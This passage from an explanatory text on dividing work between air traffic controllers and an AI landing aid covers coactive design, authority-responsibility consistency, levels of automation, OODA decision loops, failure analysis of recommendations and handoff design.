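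IHMC won the competition with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of a team with 39. The teams differed in their people and software as well as their design methods, and the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed. Johnson and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the competition an excellent evaluation of different approaches to human-machine design. They also concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

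IHMC used coactive design again for its operator interface in DARPA's 2015 challenge. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016) reports that the team scored as many points as the winner but came second because it took longer. This was another ranking, not a controlled comparison of design methods. Roboticists still use the approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, cites coactive design as the motivation for the interfaces through which experts write and supervise a robot's behaviour. This use is evidence that people find the method useful, but not that it works better than an alternative.

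Zach wrote his master's thesis for a US Marine Corps project to combine Marines with air and ground robots on reconnaissance missions. He extended the table to three kinds of agent and derived requirements for each stage of planning and carrying out a mission. In one example, a Marine uses a tablet to mark the area a robot should scan. Moving the boundary by a few millimetres seems trivial to the Marine but could add three hours and a refuelling stop to the robot's work. Zach therefore wanted the screen to show the scanning time as the boundary moved, which is a requirement for predictability. He did not compare coactive design with another method because he had found no other that would generate requirements for teams of robots and Marines.

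Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, continued this work with a ground robot that replaces one member of a four-person fire team. They built a decision tree from Marine Corps doctrine on contact with the enemy and analysed the dependences at each decision. They analysed the team leader separately from the other Marines because the same information has different consequences depending on who has it first. For example, if the robot sees the enemy first, it has to tell others, and the messages that follow differ from those sent when the leader sees the enemy first. Their benchmark was a well-trained human team rather than a human-robot team designed by another method, and they relied on assumptions about what the future robot would be able to do.

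### Costs of the method

The table grows quickly if every agent takes a turn as performer, because two agents need four coloured cells per row, three need nine and four need sixteen. A landing table with 40 rows that covered the controller, the planning controller, the supervisor and the AI would have 640 cells. Zach had to split his tables into sections to present them, and he added grey for agents that had no part in a piece of work. In his example of keeping the airspace clear for an aerial robot, the grey removed seven of the nine cells.

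Someone has to judge each remaining cell. Zach relied partly on his experience as an infantry officer, and Wilcox and Chenoweth on their assumptions about the robot. Yellow could describe an AI that makes a mistake once a month or one that does so every ten minutes. Interviews make these judgements better informed, but analysts still have to interpret the answers. According to the MITRE guide, analysts don't need to measure how far they agree unless they are doing formal research, but they should start by working through the same interview together. The colours also change with the design, so analysts have to keep updating the table. The IHMC operator, for example, couldn't see the hose until the team built a video display.

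It has no column for time either. Suppose the controller takes five seconds to check a revised landing order and put it into effect. Four revisions spread over an hour would hardly matter, but four revisions while she is handling an unexpected landing request would add 20 seconds to the 115 seconds of work estimated earlier for the recommending AI. The colours would be the same in both cases.

The colours also don't show what an agent is permitted to do. The AI is green for finding a gap in the traffic, but somebody still has to decide whether it may put an aircraft there.

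## Assigning authority and responsibility

An agent may be able to do a task but lack permission, or have permission but lack the time or information to use it. A model from research on highly automated cars and trucks sets out how ability, authority, control and responsibility should fit together, which helps designers find both problems before the system is built. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer et al., 2024) relates the same four concepts to accountability and to the debate about human control over weapons.

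### The consistency rule

The model's central rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. For any piece of work,

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they are not allowed to influence, and unwise to let an agent do something it cannot do properly. The inequality leaves out control because an agent with both ability and authority still has to act to exercise control. In the model, whoever had more control should also carry more of the responsibility.

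Suppose the controller's other work leaves her only six minutes in a busy hour to check the AI's 90 speed instructions. At 8 seconds each, she can check 45. She has the authority to override all 90 and is responsible for all 90, so her authority and responsibility are both twice her ability. More authority would not help her, but the designer could free more of her time, reduce the number of instructions that need a check, or make someone else responsible for the other 45.

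The AI itself can't be held responsible, so the model assigns a machine's share of responsibility to the people behind it. Typically, developers are responsible for making the machine behave correctly by the standards of the time, and operators are responsible for using it as its manual describes.

Designers sometimes knowingly give people authority that they may not be able to use well. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver could still override the car, despite being in no position to judge whether to do so. The engineers accepted this because liability law and regulations required that a driver could always override the automation. Designers have to justify such a mismatch, but they may have a good reason for it.

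### Permission to change who is in control

Permission to exercise control is separate from change authority, which is permission to change who holds control. In the landing case, the supervisor may switch the AI on or off but never spaces aircraft, while the controller who spaces them may not switch the AI on. In normal driving, the HAVEit driver could choose among three modes with different amounts of automation, while the car could only suggest a change.

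Designers can cause conflicts if they give a person permission to act but forget permission to stop the AI from doing the same thing. For example, if an air traffic controller may give pilots speeds but cannot stop the AI from giving them too, a pilot could receive 180 knots from one and 210 from the other.

The model comes with a diagram that shows both permissions. A designer draws it as follows.

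1. Draw a horizontal scale from fully manual on the left to fully automatic on the right. Each point is a way to divide control, so at 20 percent the machine has 20 percent of the control and the person has 80.
2. Above the scale, draw a bar covering every division the person can handle. Below it, draw one for the machine.
3. Mark the divisions that the design permits, usually a few small blocks, one for each mode. Give the current mode a solid outline and the other available modes a dashed one.
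4. Draw an arrow for each agent in the direction it may shift control. A solid arrow means that the agent may make the change, and a dashed arrow means that it may only propose one.
5. Write C where control is supposed to lie and R where responsibility lies.

This example uses made-up percentages for spacing aircraft in steady traffic. The controller's bar covers the full scale, but the AI's bar stops at 80 percent because the AI cannot hear a pilot refuse an instruction. The permitted blocks are at 0 percent (AI off), 20 percent (AI recommends) and 80 percent (AI issues speeds). The block at 20 percent has the solid outline, and C is in that block. R is at the far left because the controller is responsible for all the spacing.

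The AI's arrow is dashed in both directions. The controller's arrow is solid to the left and dashed to the right because she may stop the AI from issuing speeds but has to ask the supervisor before it can start issuing them. The original diagram has room for only one human, so the supervisor needs an extra arrow, solid in both directions.

When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the AI's ability drops to 20 percent until someone enters the aircraft's fuel state. The AI can no longer handle a mode that gives it 80 percent of the control, so the design has to make that mode unavailable. If the AI was issuing speed instructions at that moment, that task returns to a controller who has just become busy.

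The percentages are the weak part of the diagram, because nobody has a way to measure 80 percent of control. The positions are still informative. When the AI issues speeds, control (C) moves to 80 while responsibility (R) stays at 0, which shows immediately that the agent with most of the control is not the one that answers for the work. The diagram also covers only one task in one situation. The running case has four functions and three traffic situations, so it would need 11 diagrams, because one of the 12 combinations does not occur.

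### Two meanings of authority

In this model, authority is permission to execute a task. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) instead defines it as the requirement to execute a task. The difference matters when something goes wrong.

Suppose an AI issues speed instructions to arriving aircraft and the air traffic controller may override any of them. One aircraft gets no instruction and starts catching up with the one ahead. If authority means permission to act, both the AI and the controller had it, and neither broke a rule by staying silent. If authority means a requirement to act, the AI failed to do its task.

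The choice of definition also affects what an analyst finds before anything goes wrong. Under the first definition, the controller has both authority over the speeds, because she may override them, and responsibility for them, so the analyst sees no problem. Under the second, the AI has the authority and she has the responsibility, so the analyst will ask who is going to check 90 instructions an hour. A design record therefore needs to list, separately for each task, the agent that must do it and any other agents that may.

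### Mismatches and the work they hide

Ijtsma and colleagues point out that extra work arises when one agent has the authority to perform a task and another is responsible for it. The responsible agent has to find out what happened, monitor the agent doing the task and perhaps step in. This takes time and information, but a list of who does which task doesn't show it. In their simulations of 25 allocations, an agent's total load depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it had to do.

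How much work is hidden depends on what monitoring involves. The controller could watch the radar and confirm that the gaps are right. She could also check that the AI has the current landing order and the right fuel state, which would reveal a problem earlier but take longer. If the design specifies only that she should "monitor the AI", she has to guess which kind of monitoring her employer expects.

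Ijtsma and colleagues credit the idea to David Woods, who called it a "responsibility/authority double-bind". In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a computer consultant that asks a person for data and returns a solution. The person answers for the outcome and can in principle reject the solution. In practice, Woods argued, people may reject every solution, finding reasons to call the machine unreliable, or they may stop deciding because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over authority and responsibility together.

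The second outcome could arise as follows. Suppose the AI makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are poor. The controller rejects 8 of those 10 but also rejects one in ten of the 190 good ones, so 19 of her 27 overrides are wrong. If her manager reviews every override, she will soon learn to accept whatever the AI recommends.

A double bind can arise even in the basic landing case, where the controller both sets the order and answers for it, so her authority and responsibility match on paper. Because a design can pass this formal check and still contain a double bind, the designer also has to examine whether she can really reject a proposed solution. Woods was analysing a hypothetical system, although he cited earlier reports of the same problem with decision aids and automated process control. His remedy was to give people evidence that helps them reach a decision, instead of a finished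 solution to accept or reject.

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett observe that people dividing work among humans consider who will be responsible for it, but when assigning work to a machine, they often ask only whether it can execute the task under expected conditions. The paper suggests that this is why designers overlook mismatches between authority and responsibility.

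Mismatches are simple to count, but the total depends on an assumption about machines. The Georgia Tech report by Johnson compared four ways of dividing work between a pilot and cockpit automation during descent. The four had three, two, one and no mismatched functions, in order from most automated to most manual. In the most automated version, the automation handled the vertical path, the waypoints and communication with air traffic control, but the pilot was responsible for all three.

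In these counts, the autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, on the assumption that regulators have certified it for those basic tasks. If the pilot is responsible for them too, each count rises by three, to six, five, four and three, and even the mostly manual cockpit has hidden monitoring. Certification can therefore determine whether a pilot has to keep checking the autopilot, even though it doesn't make the autopilot morally responsible.

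When the pilot model reached its workload limit in the report's simulated flights, it dropped the extra monitoring that a mismatch between authority and responsibility requires. The modellers had given most monitoring a low priority, so this result follows from their assumption and is not evidence about real pilots. If real pilots have the same priorities, they will drop these checks when the cockpit is busiest.

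### Recording the assignment in a task model

A task model is a tree that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and shows which happen in sequence, which are alternatives and which can overlap. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) extends a notation called HAMSTERS to record function, authority and responsibility separately. Each role has its own tree, which shows which tasks belong to the person and which to the software. Events link the trees; for example, a click in the person's tree starts a calculation in the software's.

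A crown marks a task in which an agent has the right to make the decision. A pair of scales marks a task that sets the expected result or affects the actual one, and arrows connect the task to those results. For the landing order, the crown would go on the controller's task of choosing the order. The scales would go on both her choice and the AI's calculation. If she chose fourth place for the new aircraft and the AI then recorded third, the model would show both results and the step where they diverged.

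A scales symbol on the AI's task means that the AI influenced the outcome, which is a weaker sense of responsibility than being answerable to a regulator. A designer who uses the notation still has to record legal responsibility separately. Bouzekri and colleagues demonstrated the notation only on a number game between a person and a computer, and did not test whether it leads to better designs. An air traffic model would have far more tasks and events to track.

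### Levels of automation

Many designers use the much shorter ten-level scale of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the original in 1978 after studying remotely operated underwater robots. Bouzekri and colleagues worked out what a later, simplified version implies about authority and responsibility.

| Level | What the computer does | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
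| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses | Computer | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Computer, though the person may ask | Computer |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer | Computer |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Mostly computer | Person after a veto, otherwise computer |
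| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Mostly computer | Shared after approval, otherwise person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Mostly person | Shared if the person takes it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Mostly person | Shared if the person picks one |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Person | Person |
| 1 | Offers no help | Person | Person |

The basic landing AI is at level 4. The variant that issues speeds is at level 6 if the controller has time to veto them, and at level 7 if it only informs her afterwards.

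Bouzekri and colleagues expected authority, responsibility and work to shift steadily to the computer as the level rose, but the shift was not steady. A person has more to do at level 8, where she must ask for information, than at level 7, where the computer provides it without being asked. The last column is also doubtful for air traffic control, because it assigns responsibility to the computer at level 7, while the controller in the running case is still responsible for the spacing. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the human factors researcher David Kaber listed several criticisms of such scales, including that they fail to identify who is responsible for outcomes.

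Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), the robotics researchers behind coactive design, object to the scale itself in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They say it mixes taskwork, such as selecting an action, with teamwork, such as telling someone about it. They also doubt that a higher level means more power for the machine. An AI that shows a controller three of the seven possible places for a new aircraft is only at level 3, but it has ruled out four places that she may never consider.

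The original scale's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Landing a stream of aircraft involves many steps at once, and the AI may be at a different level for each. Feigh and Pritchett's objection, that a busy person may just obey a system at a low level, applies even to a single step.

Kaber and another human factors researcher, Mica Endsley, defend levels of automation. According to the National Academies report's summary of their case, levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people. Levels can also change during operation, and they describe a choice that designers have to make anyway. The experiments have revealed what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results when everything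 works but can make them worse when the automation fails. Intermediate levels keep people better informed than full automation does, though generally not well enough to solve this problem.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether such findings apply to professionals doing complex work. In a review of 18 experiments, they found only four whose participants were not students, and they added their own study of licensed nuclear operators. Of the 15 correlations they list between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness, 12 were zero. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the review's ranking method, and five studies are too few to rule out an effect, but the results give a designer little basis for predicting how level 6 would affect a working controller.

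Practitioners disagree about whether to define automation by levels. SAE, the car industry's standards body, has adopted six levels of driving automation, which Flemisch and colleagues trace partly to a scale based on the relationship between a rider and a horse. Several airlines wrote policies with rigid levels but later dropped them. A working group quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning explained that pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that do not fit a single sequence of levels.

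A level of automation is a poor specification because a developer cannot tell from "Level 4", for example, who may let the landing AI start issuing speeds, or who is responsible if it delays an aircraft that is short of fuel. Levels are still a reasonable shorthand for a single decision, and the lumberjack effect is a good reason to worry about high ones.

### An authority table for the landing system

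A table can hold what the level leaves out. Designers can build and check one in five steps.

1. List the tasks, including teamwork and every decision about who is in control.
2. For each task, name one agent that must do it, then any others that may.
3. Name the person or organisation that answers for the outcome.
4. Check that whoever answers has permission to affect the outcome, and that every agent with permission has the ability in each situation where the task arises.
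5. If one agent must do the task and another answers for it, add the resulting monitoring as a new row and check that too.

The assignments below are invented examples for the variant in which the AI issues speeds. Change authority has its own row because deciding who is in control is also a task that someone can do badly.

| Task | Must do it | May also do it | Answers for it | Result of the check |
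|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how urgent a request is | Controller | Planning controller | Controller | Passes |
| Set the landing order | Controller, advised by AI | Nobody | Controller | Passes on paper, but a double bind is possible |
| Issue speed instructions | AI | Controller | Controller | Mismatch |
| Notice that a pilot has not complied | Nobody named | Controller, AI | Controller | Nobody has the duty |
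| Keep arrivals to the agreed number per hour | AI | Controller | Planning controller | Mismatch, and responsibility exceeds authority |
| Decide whether the AI may issue speeds | Supervisor | Controller, but only to stop it | Supervisor | Authority may exceed ability |

The interface should let the controller move one aircraft in the landing order, instead of only accepting or refusing the whole sequence. Her employer should also not require a written justification each time she moves one.

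The mismatch over speeds creates a new row, "check the AI's speed instructions", which the controller must do and answer for. That row fails too, because she has only six minutes for checking in the busy hour, enough for 45 of the 90 instructions. One fix is for the air traffic organisation to approve a range of routine speeds and answer for any instruction within it, an arrangement similar to autopilot certification. If 30 instructions fall outside the range, she can check them all in four minutes.

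Noticing non-compliance is two tasks. The AI can take the first, spotting on radar that an aircraft has not slowed down, and the controller can take the second, acting on a spoken refusal. Giving the AI the first task creates another small mismatch, so it has to alert the controller.

The planning controller is responsible for the hourly flow but cannot speak to pilots or change the AI's speeds. She could be allowed to set a limit that the AI must stay within, or someone else could be made responsible for the flow. If the supervisor cannot see how busy the controller is, she may switch the AI to issuing speeds at a bad moment. The supervisor needs either a display of the controller's workload or a rule that the controller must agree to the switch first.

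Ability can also fall over a long shift, and a single check will miss the decline. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* proposes an index that rates how clear people's decisions are, whether they can sustain their decision-making, and how much strain it causes them. So far, only conceptual analysis and scenarios support the index.

If the controller has to check the 30 unusual speed instructions before pilots hear them, the AI must wait for her. How long it can wait depends on how fast the traffic changes and how often she and the AI each check the traffic.

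## Mapping the decision loops

A map of the team's decision loops records when the AI and the controller each look at the traffic, when each decides, and where information passes between them. A designer needs this to judge whether it is safe for one to wait for the other. For example, while the AI holds an unusual speed instruction for the controller to check, one aircraft may keep catching up with the one ahead.

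### Observe, orient, decide, act

A common model of a decision loop, known as OODA, has four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from his studies of fighter pilots in the Korean and Vietnam wars and of older military strategy. *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* (Blaha, 2018) describes the stages. After an unexpected landing request, they might look like this.

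- Observe: take in information. The controller sees the traffic on radar and hears the pilot ask to land.
- Orient: work out what the information means, using experience and what is already known. The aircraft is short of fuel, so it cannot circle for long.
- Decide: choose a course of action, or go back for more information. The controller puts the aircraft fourth.
- Act: carry out the choice. She gives the pilots their instructions, then watches the radar to see whether a gap opens.

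Boyd's only diagram of the loop has orienting at its centre, with two shortcuts leading out of it. People often draw the loop as a simple circle instead, which Rick Dove and Mike Yokell object to in *Engineering In and For Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). One shortcut runs straight to action, because people handle familiar situations with a practised response and make no separate decision. A controller may handle a routine arrival this way, and a design that makes her confirm each one would add a step to her work. The other shortcut runs back to observing, because expectations filter what people notice. Dove and Yokell cite an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk among the players.

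Boyd's model names the stages but says nothing about how long they take. A designer has to measure or estimate the times.

### In, on and out of the loop

As defined earlier, a controller is in the loop if nothing goes ahead without her approval. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the same distinction in causal terms. They define a person in the loop as a necessary link in producing the decision, and a person on the loop as someone outside the normal causal chain who can correct what it produces. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, an Air Force Institute of Technology presentation, use a stricter test, which requires a person in the loop to take part in every stage, in parallel with the AI.

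The same controller can get different labels under these definitions. Suppose she sees only a finished landing order and an "accept" button. She is in the loop by the approval test, because the order cannot take effect without her. But she is closer to being on the loop by Couch and Miller's test, because the AI has already selected and interpreted the data. The label is not very informative unless the designer also specifies which stages she takes part in.

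Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on the decision. Couch and Miller's example is a pilot who has to identify another aircraft as friendly, neutral or hostile. The pilot is in the loop for the final identification but on the loop for the sensors, the merging of their data and the AI's recommendation. Similarly, the landing controller could be in the loop for the landing order, on the loop for routine speeds and out of the loop for the arrival-time predictions that both rely on.

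A loop label can be meaningless if the person has too little time to respond. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) assigns a loop label to each of eight levels of automation for uncrewed naval boats. At level 4 ("in the loop"), the person picks one of the tasks that the automation proposes, but the automation goes ahead with its own choice if the person does not pick in time. At level 5 ("on the loop"), it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. A controller who is too busy to answer gets the same result at both levels. If she had 5 seconds to respond but needed 20 to understand the proposal, she would have no real influence at either level.

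By Baum and Laux's test, the person at level 4 is not in the loop, because the system can produce a decision without that person. Baum and Laux also point out that someone can be in the loop without overseeing anything, for example by clicking "approve" on every decision without judging it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes people who oversee a system by monitoring it in real time from those who review its logs periodically. A log review might improve next month's landing orders, but it comes too late to separate two aircraft that are already too close.

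"Out of the loop" can describe a design, such as van Tuijn and colleagues' level 8, where the person sets a mission and then can neither follow it nor intervene. It can also describe a person who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track. Blaha adds that the machine can be out of the loop too, if it misses a message from the person and carries on with incomplete information. This happens to the landing AI whenever the controller changes the order by radio and nobody tells the AI.

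A requirement can specify what the label leaves out: "The controller shall approve each change to the landing order before pilots hear it, shall be able to see the arrival times and fuel states on which it is based, and shall have at least 30 seconds to respond. If the controller does not respond, the existing order shall remain in force."

Couch and Miller conclude that, for a single decision, a person cannot be in the loop while an AI speeds the decision up. This follows from their strict definition, which requires the person to take part in every stage and so limits each stage to human speed. Under the approval test, an AI can speed up the decision while the person stays in the loop. If the controller needs 45 seconds to find a place for a new aircraft by herself, but 20 to assess a place the AI has found, the AI saves 25 seconds and she still decides, but she does less of the observing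 and orienting herself.

Couch and Miller suggest putting people on the loop for lower-level decisions and in the loop for higher-level ones. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes something similar for military robots, because direct human control sacrifices the speed needed to decide faster than an enemy. Air traffic controllers face no enemy, and getting a landing order two seconds sooner helps them little when the aircraft need minutes to fly it. Even for military uses, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that the emphasis on speed ignores how complex human-machine teaming is.

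### Two loops and the points where they meet

Blaha proposed giving the machine its own loop, with the same four stages as a person's. The machine's hardware, software and stored knowledge shape how it orients, while a person relies on background and experience. The machine may also make several decisions in one pass. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also describes a person and a machine running the same kind of loop on a shared task, and warns against treating the person as a fixed checkpoint.

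The two loops can be concurrent or integrated. Concurrent loops run independently, and the agents send each other messages. The receiver treats a message as another observation and handles it on returning to the Observe stage. In integrated loops, one agent's action is what the other observes. For example, a satellite operator sees the satellites only through the machine. If one agent drops out, concurrent work can continue but integrated work stops.

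The landing system has both concurrent and integrated loops. The controller can set the landing order from radar and radio if the AI fails, so those loops are concurrent. The loops for unusual speed instructions are integrated because the AI cannot send one until the controller approves it.

Waiting for the other agent to look again can use up most of the available time. In a made-up case, two aircraft at the same height are 6 nautical miles apart and must stay at least 5 apart, but the one behind is 30 knots faster. The gap shrinks by half a nautical mile a minute and reaches the minimum in 120 seconds. If the pilot needs 45 seconds to respond and slow down, the instruction has to go out within 75 seconds.

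| Step | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| AI next reads the radar | 5 seconds |
| Controller next looks at the AI's list | 60 seconds |
| Controller checks the instruction | 8 seconds |
| **Total** | **73 seconds** |

That leaves two seconds, which a single radio call would use up. An alert could shorten the 60-second wait. The AI could also raise the problem at 7 miles instead of 6, which would add two minutes.

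Advice can also arrive too early, before the person has had time to orient. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people given instant advice by an AI averaged 87.1 percent accuracy when the advice was right, but 50.2 percent when it was deceptive and the workload was high. The paper attributes the drop to instant advice pre-empting people's own deliberation. These two figures cannot establish that, because the advice was instant in both cases. A cautious designer might still let the controller mark a place for the new aircraft before the AI shows its suggestion.

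LaMonica, Drnec and Miller (2022) used paired loops to analyse military aviation command and control. According to Larwood and colleagues, who call the resulting diagrams OODA² diagrams, they show a person's loop, a machine's loop and the points where the two exchange information. The two loops may run at very different rates. Larwood and colleagues considered the approach limited because it was not part of a defined engineering process and had no general list of the ways an exchange could fail. Their own method, published in 2025, adds both the process and the list.

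### From a diagram to a list of failures

The method has five steps. The analyst begins with an activity diagram, a flow chart with a separate lane for each agent. A simplified version for the landing sequence looks like this.

| Stage | Controller's lane | AI's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Takes in the traffic, the request and the AI's recommendation | Takes in the available data |
| Orient | Assesses the situation | Assesses the situation |
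| Decide | Finds a place for the aircraft, then chooses between her plan and the AI's | Finds a place for the aircraft |
| Act | Puts the chosen order into effect | Displays its recommendation |

The analyst then marks every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. Each one ends at the receiver's Observe stage. Larwood and colleagues give four examples. Two carry information the AI has observed to the controller, one carries the AI's recommendation to her, and one carries her decision back to the AI.

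In the third step, the analyst checks each crossing against general lists of failures, which Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens covers disuse, where the person ignores useful AI output, and misuse, where the person relies on the output in a way the designer did not intend. Another lens has six questions about the output itself. The landing examples below are made up.

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
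|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One order in 50 puts two aircraft too close together |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Small aircraft nearly always land last |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Recalculating with identical data changes the order |
| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | A one-second change in an arrival time reshuffles four aircraft |
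| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of confidence and report it? | A guessed fuel state looks the same as a confirmed one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | The orders stop making sense when the runway closes |

The fourth step turns the general failures into specific ones. Larwood and colleagues do this for the crossing that carries the AI's recommendation.

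| General failure | Specific failure |
|---|---|
| The output is unstable | The recommended sequence changes frequently |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The recommendation is incomprehensible |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The recommendation takes too much thought to understand |

Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible causes of the incomprehensible recommendation: data at the edge of the conditions the AI was designed for, and an order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. The effects appear when the controller has to choose between her own plan and the AI's. After several such recommendations, she may stop trying to understand them and ignore the AI, which is disuse. Or she may accept one without understanding it, which is misuse.

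When a recommendation keeps changing, the user may wait for it to settle, then give up and use her own plan from then on. In a busy period, she may instead accept whatever version is on the screen. Both can happen even if each version is perfectly clear.

The remedies depend on the cause. For data near the design limits, Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller or designing the AI for a wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet, although they note that the limits can be hard to detect. For misuse and disuse, they suggest training, clearer output and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance. Acceptance rates would be hard to interpret, because a controller who accepts 98 percent of recommendations may be using an excellent AI or may have stopped checking.

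Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method on an invented system and do not test it. They do not report whether two analysts would find the same failures, or whether the method finds any that an established safety analysis would miss. They also give no fixed procedure for the tracing step, so its results probably depend a lot on the analyst. The example does show that an analyst can identify an unstable recommendation as a hazard from a diagram, before anyone writes the software.

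### When the AI is faster than the controller

The activity diagram shows the order of the actions but not how long they take. Larwood and colleagues mention time-dependency as a lens that others could develop. Even simple arithmetic helps. Suppose the AI revises its landing order every 5 seconds and the controller needs 20 seconds to assess one. The share of her time that this takes is

share of time = time to assess one recommendation ÷ time between recommendations.

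If a controller needs 20 seconds to handle each order and the AI sends one every 5 seconds, the work takes 20 ÷ 5, or 400 percent, of her time. It would therefore occupy four controllers full-time. If she could spare a quarter of her time, the AI could send her one new order every 80 seconds.

She may approve a sequence she has only partly read. In this made-up example, the sequence has eight aircraft, A to H. She checks two positions every 5 seconds, and at 10 seconds the AI moves aircraft E from fifth place to second.

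| Seconds | Order on the screen | Positions she checks | Aircraft she sees there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | A B C D E F G H | 1 and 2 | A, B |
| 5–10 | A B C D E F G H | 3 and 4 | C, D |
| 10–15 | A E B C D F G H | 5 and 6 | D, F |
| 15–20 | A E B C D F G H | 7 and 8 | G, H |

She has checked D twice and has not checked E, the only aircraft the AI moved. If she now presses "accept", the record will show that a controller spent 20 seconds on the order and approved it. She could start again each time the order changes, but she would never finish if it changed every 5 seconds.

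Designers could try several remedies.

| Remedy | What she approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the order fixed while she assesses it | The order she read | It may be out of date |
| Update only on a material change | Usually the order she read | Two material changes may come close together |
| Offer a new order every 80 seconds | The order she read, if she responds before the next one | An urgent request may have to wait |
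| Highlight what has changed | The latest order, if she knew the previous one well | She may miss the effect on other aircraft |

The requirement to hold the order fixed came from the interdependence table. During a 20-second hold, an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers one nautical mile, but the gap between two aircraft whose speeds differ by 30 knots changes by only about 0.17 nautical miles. New information is a bigger problem. If another pilot reports low fuel 12 seconds into her assessment, the order she is assessing won't account for it. The AI therefore has to interrupt her when a held order becomes unsafe, and recheck the order when she accepts it.

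Updating only on a material change is a form of hysteresis, in which the output changes only after the input has moved by more than a set margin. Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis for simple cases of instability but caution that it may not always be possible. Suppose one landing order would cause 300 seconds of total delay and another 298. A slight change in the wind could reverse their ranking and make the display switch orders. If the AI replaces the displayed order only when another would save at least 30 seconds, the display stays the same, and the total delay across the eight aircraft is less than 30 seconds longer than it could be. The AI would have to ignore the margin for safety problems.

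The AI must compare each new order with the one on display. If it compared each new order with its own previous calculation, ten successive 10-second improvements would never trigger an update, even though together they would save 100 seconds.

For the landing system, it makes sense to combine the two. The margin keeps trivial revisions away from the controller, and holding the order fixed ensures that she approves what she has read. The combination also adds a crossing to the diagram for the signal that a held order is out of date, and the analyst has to check it for failures too. If the signal flashed at every revision, regardless of the margin, it would interrupt her every 5 seconds.

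## Designing handoffs

Unlike most messages between the controller and the AI, a handoff changes who is steering the task, so a lost or misunderstood message can leave both of them giving instructions, or neither. Pilots in a cockpit with two sets of controls solve the same problem with three short sentences. The pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold and replies "I have the flight controls." The first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls" and lets go. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, so both pilots briefly hold the controls and the controls are never unattended.

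### The parts of a handoff

The short exchange contains every part that a handoff specification needs. The right-hand column applies the same parts to the landing system, using invented details. In this example, the AI's wind data fail while it is issuing speed instructions.

| Part | Two pilots | AI returns speed control to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The pilot flying needs to read a chart | The AI's wind data fail |
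| Who may initiate | Either pilot | The controller at any time; the AI may only ask |
| What moves | The flight controls, but not command of the aircraft | Speed instructions for all arrivals; the landing order is already hers |
| What the receiver must know | Height, heading, speed and anything unusual | The last speed sent to each aircraft, the tightest gap, and any pilot who has not complied |
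| Acknowledgement | The spoken reply | She presses "I have speeds", and the screen confirms that the AI has stopped |
| Time allowed | As long as the reply takes | 30 seconds |
| Fallback if nobody responds | The first pilot keeps flying | The AI slows any aircraft that is closing on another, and an alarm calls the supervisor |

The second pilot has usually been watching the same instruments and already knows most of what they need, so the exchange can leave that out. A controller who has been working on something else may not know what speeds the AI has sent, so the handoff has to include them.

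The row on who may initiate a handoff records each agent's change authority. A person who starts a handoff chooses the moment and is already paying attention, but she may be busy or looking elsewhere when a machine starts one. The machine may be giving work back, as in the table, or taking it from someone who seems to be making a mistake. Designers disagree more about letting a machine take work, because it then overrules a person.

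### When the person has not acted

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to work out when a machine should take over. In its first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind has not reacted. A computer in the second car can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. The computer acts only if it classifies the situation as unsafe and the driver as not braking, and either classification can be wrong.

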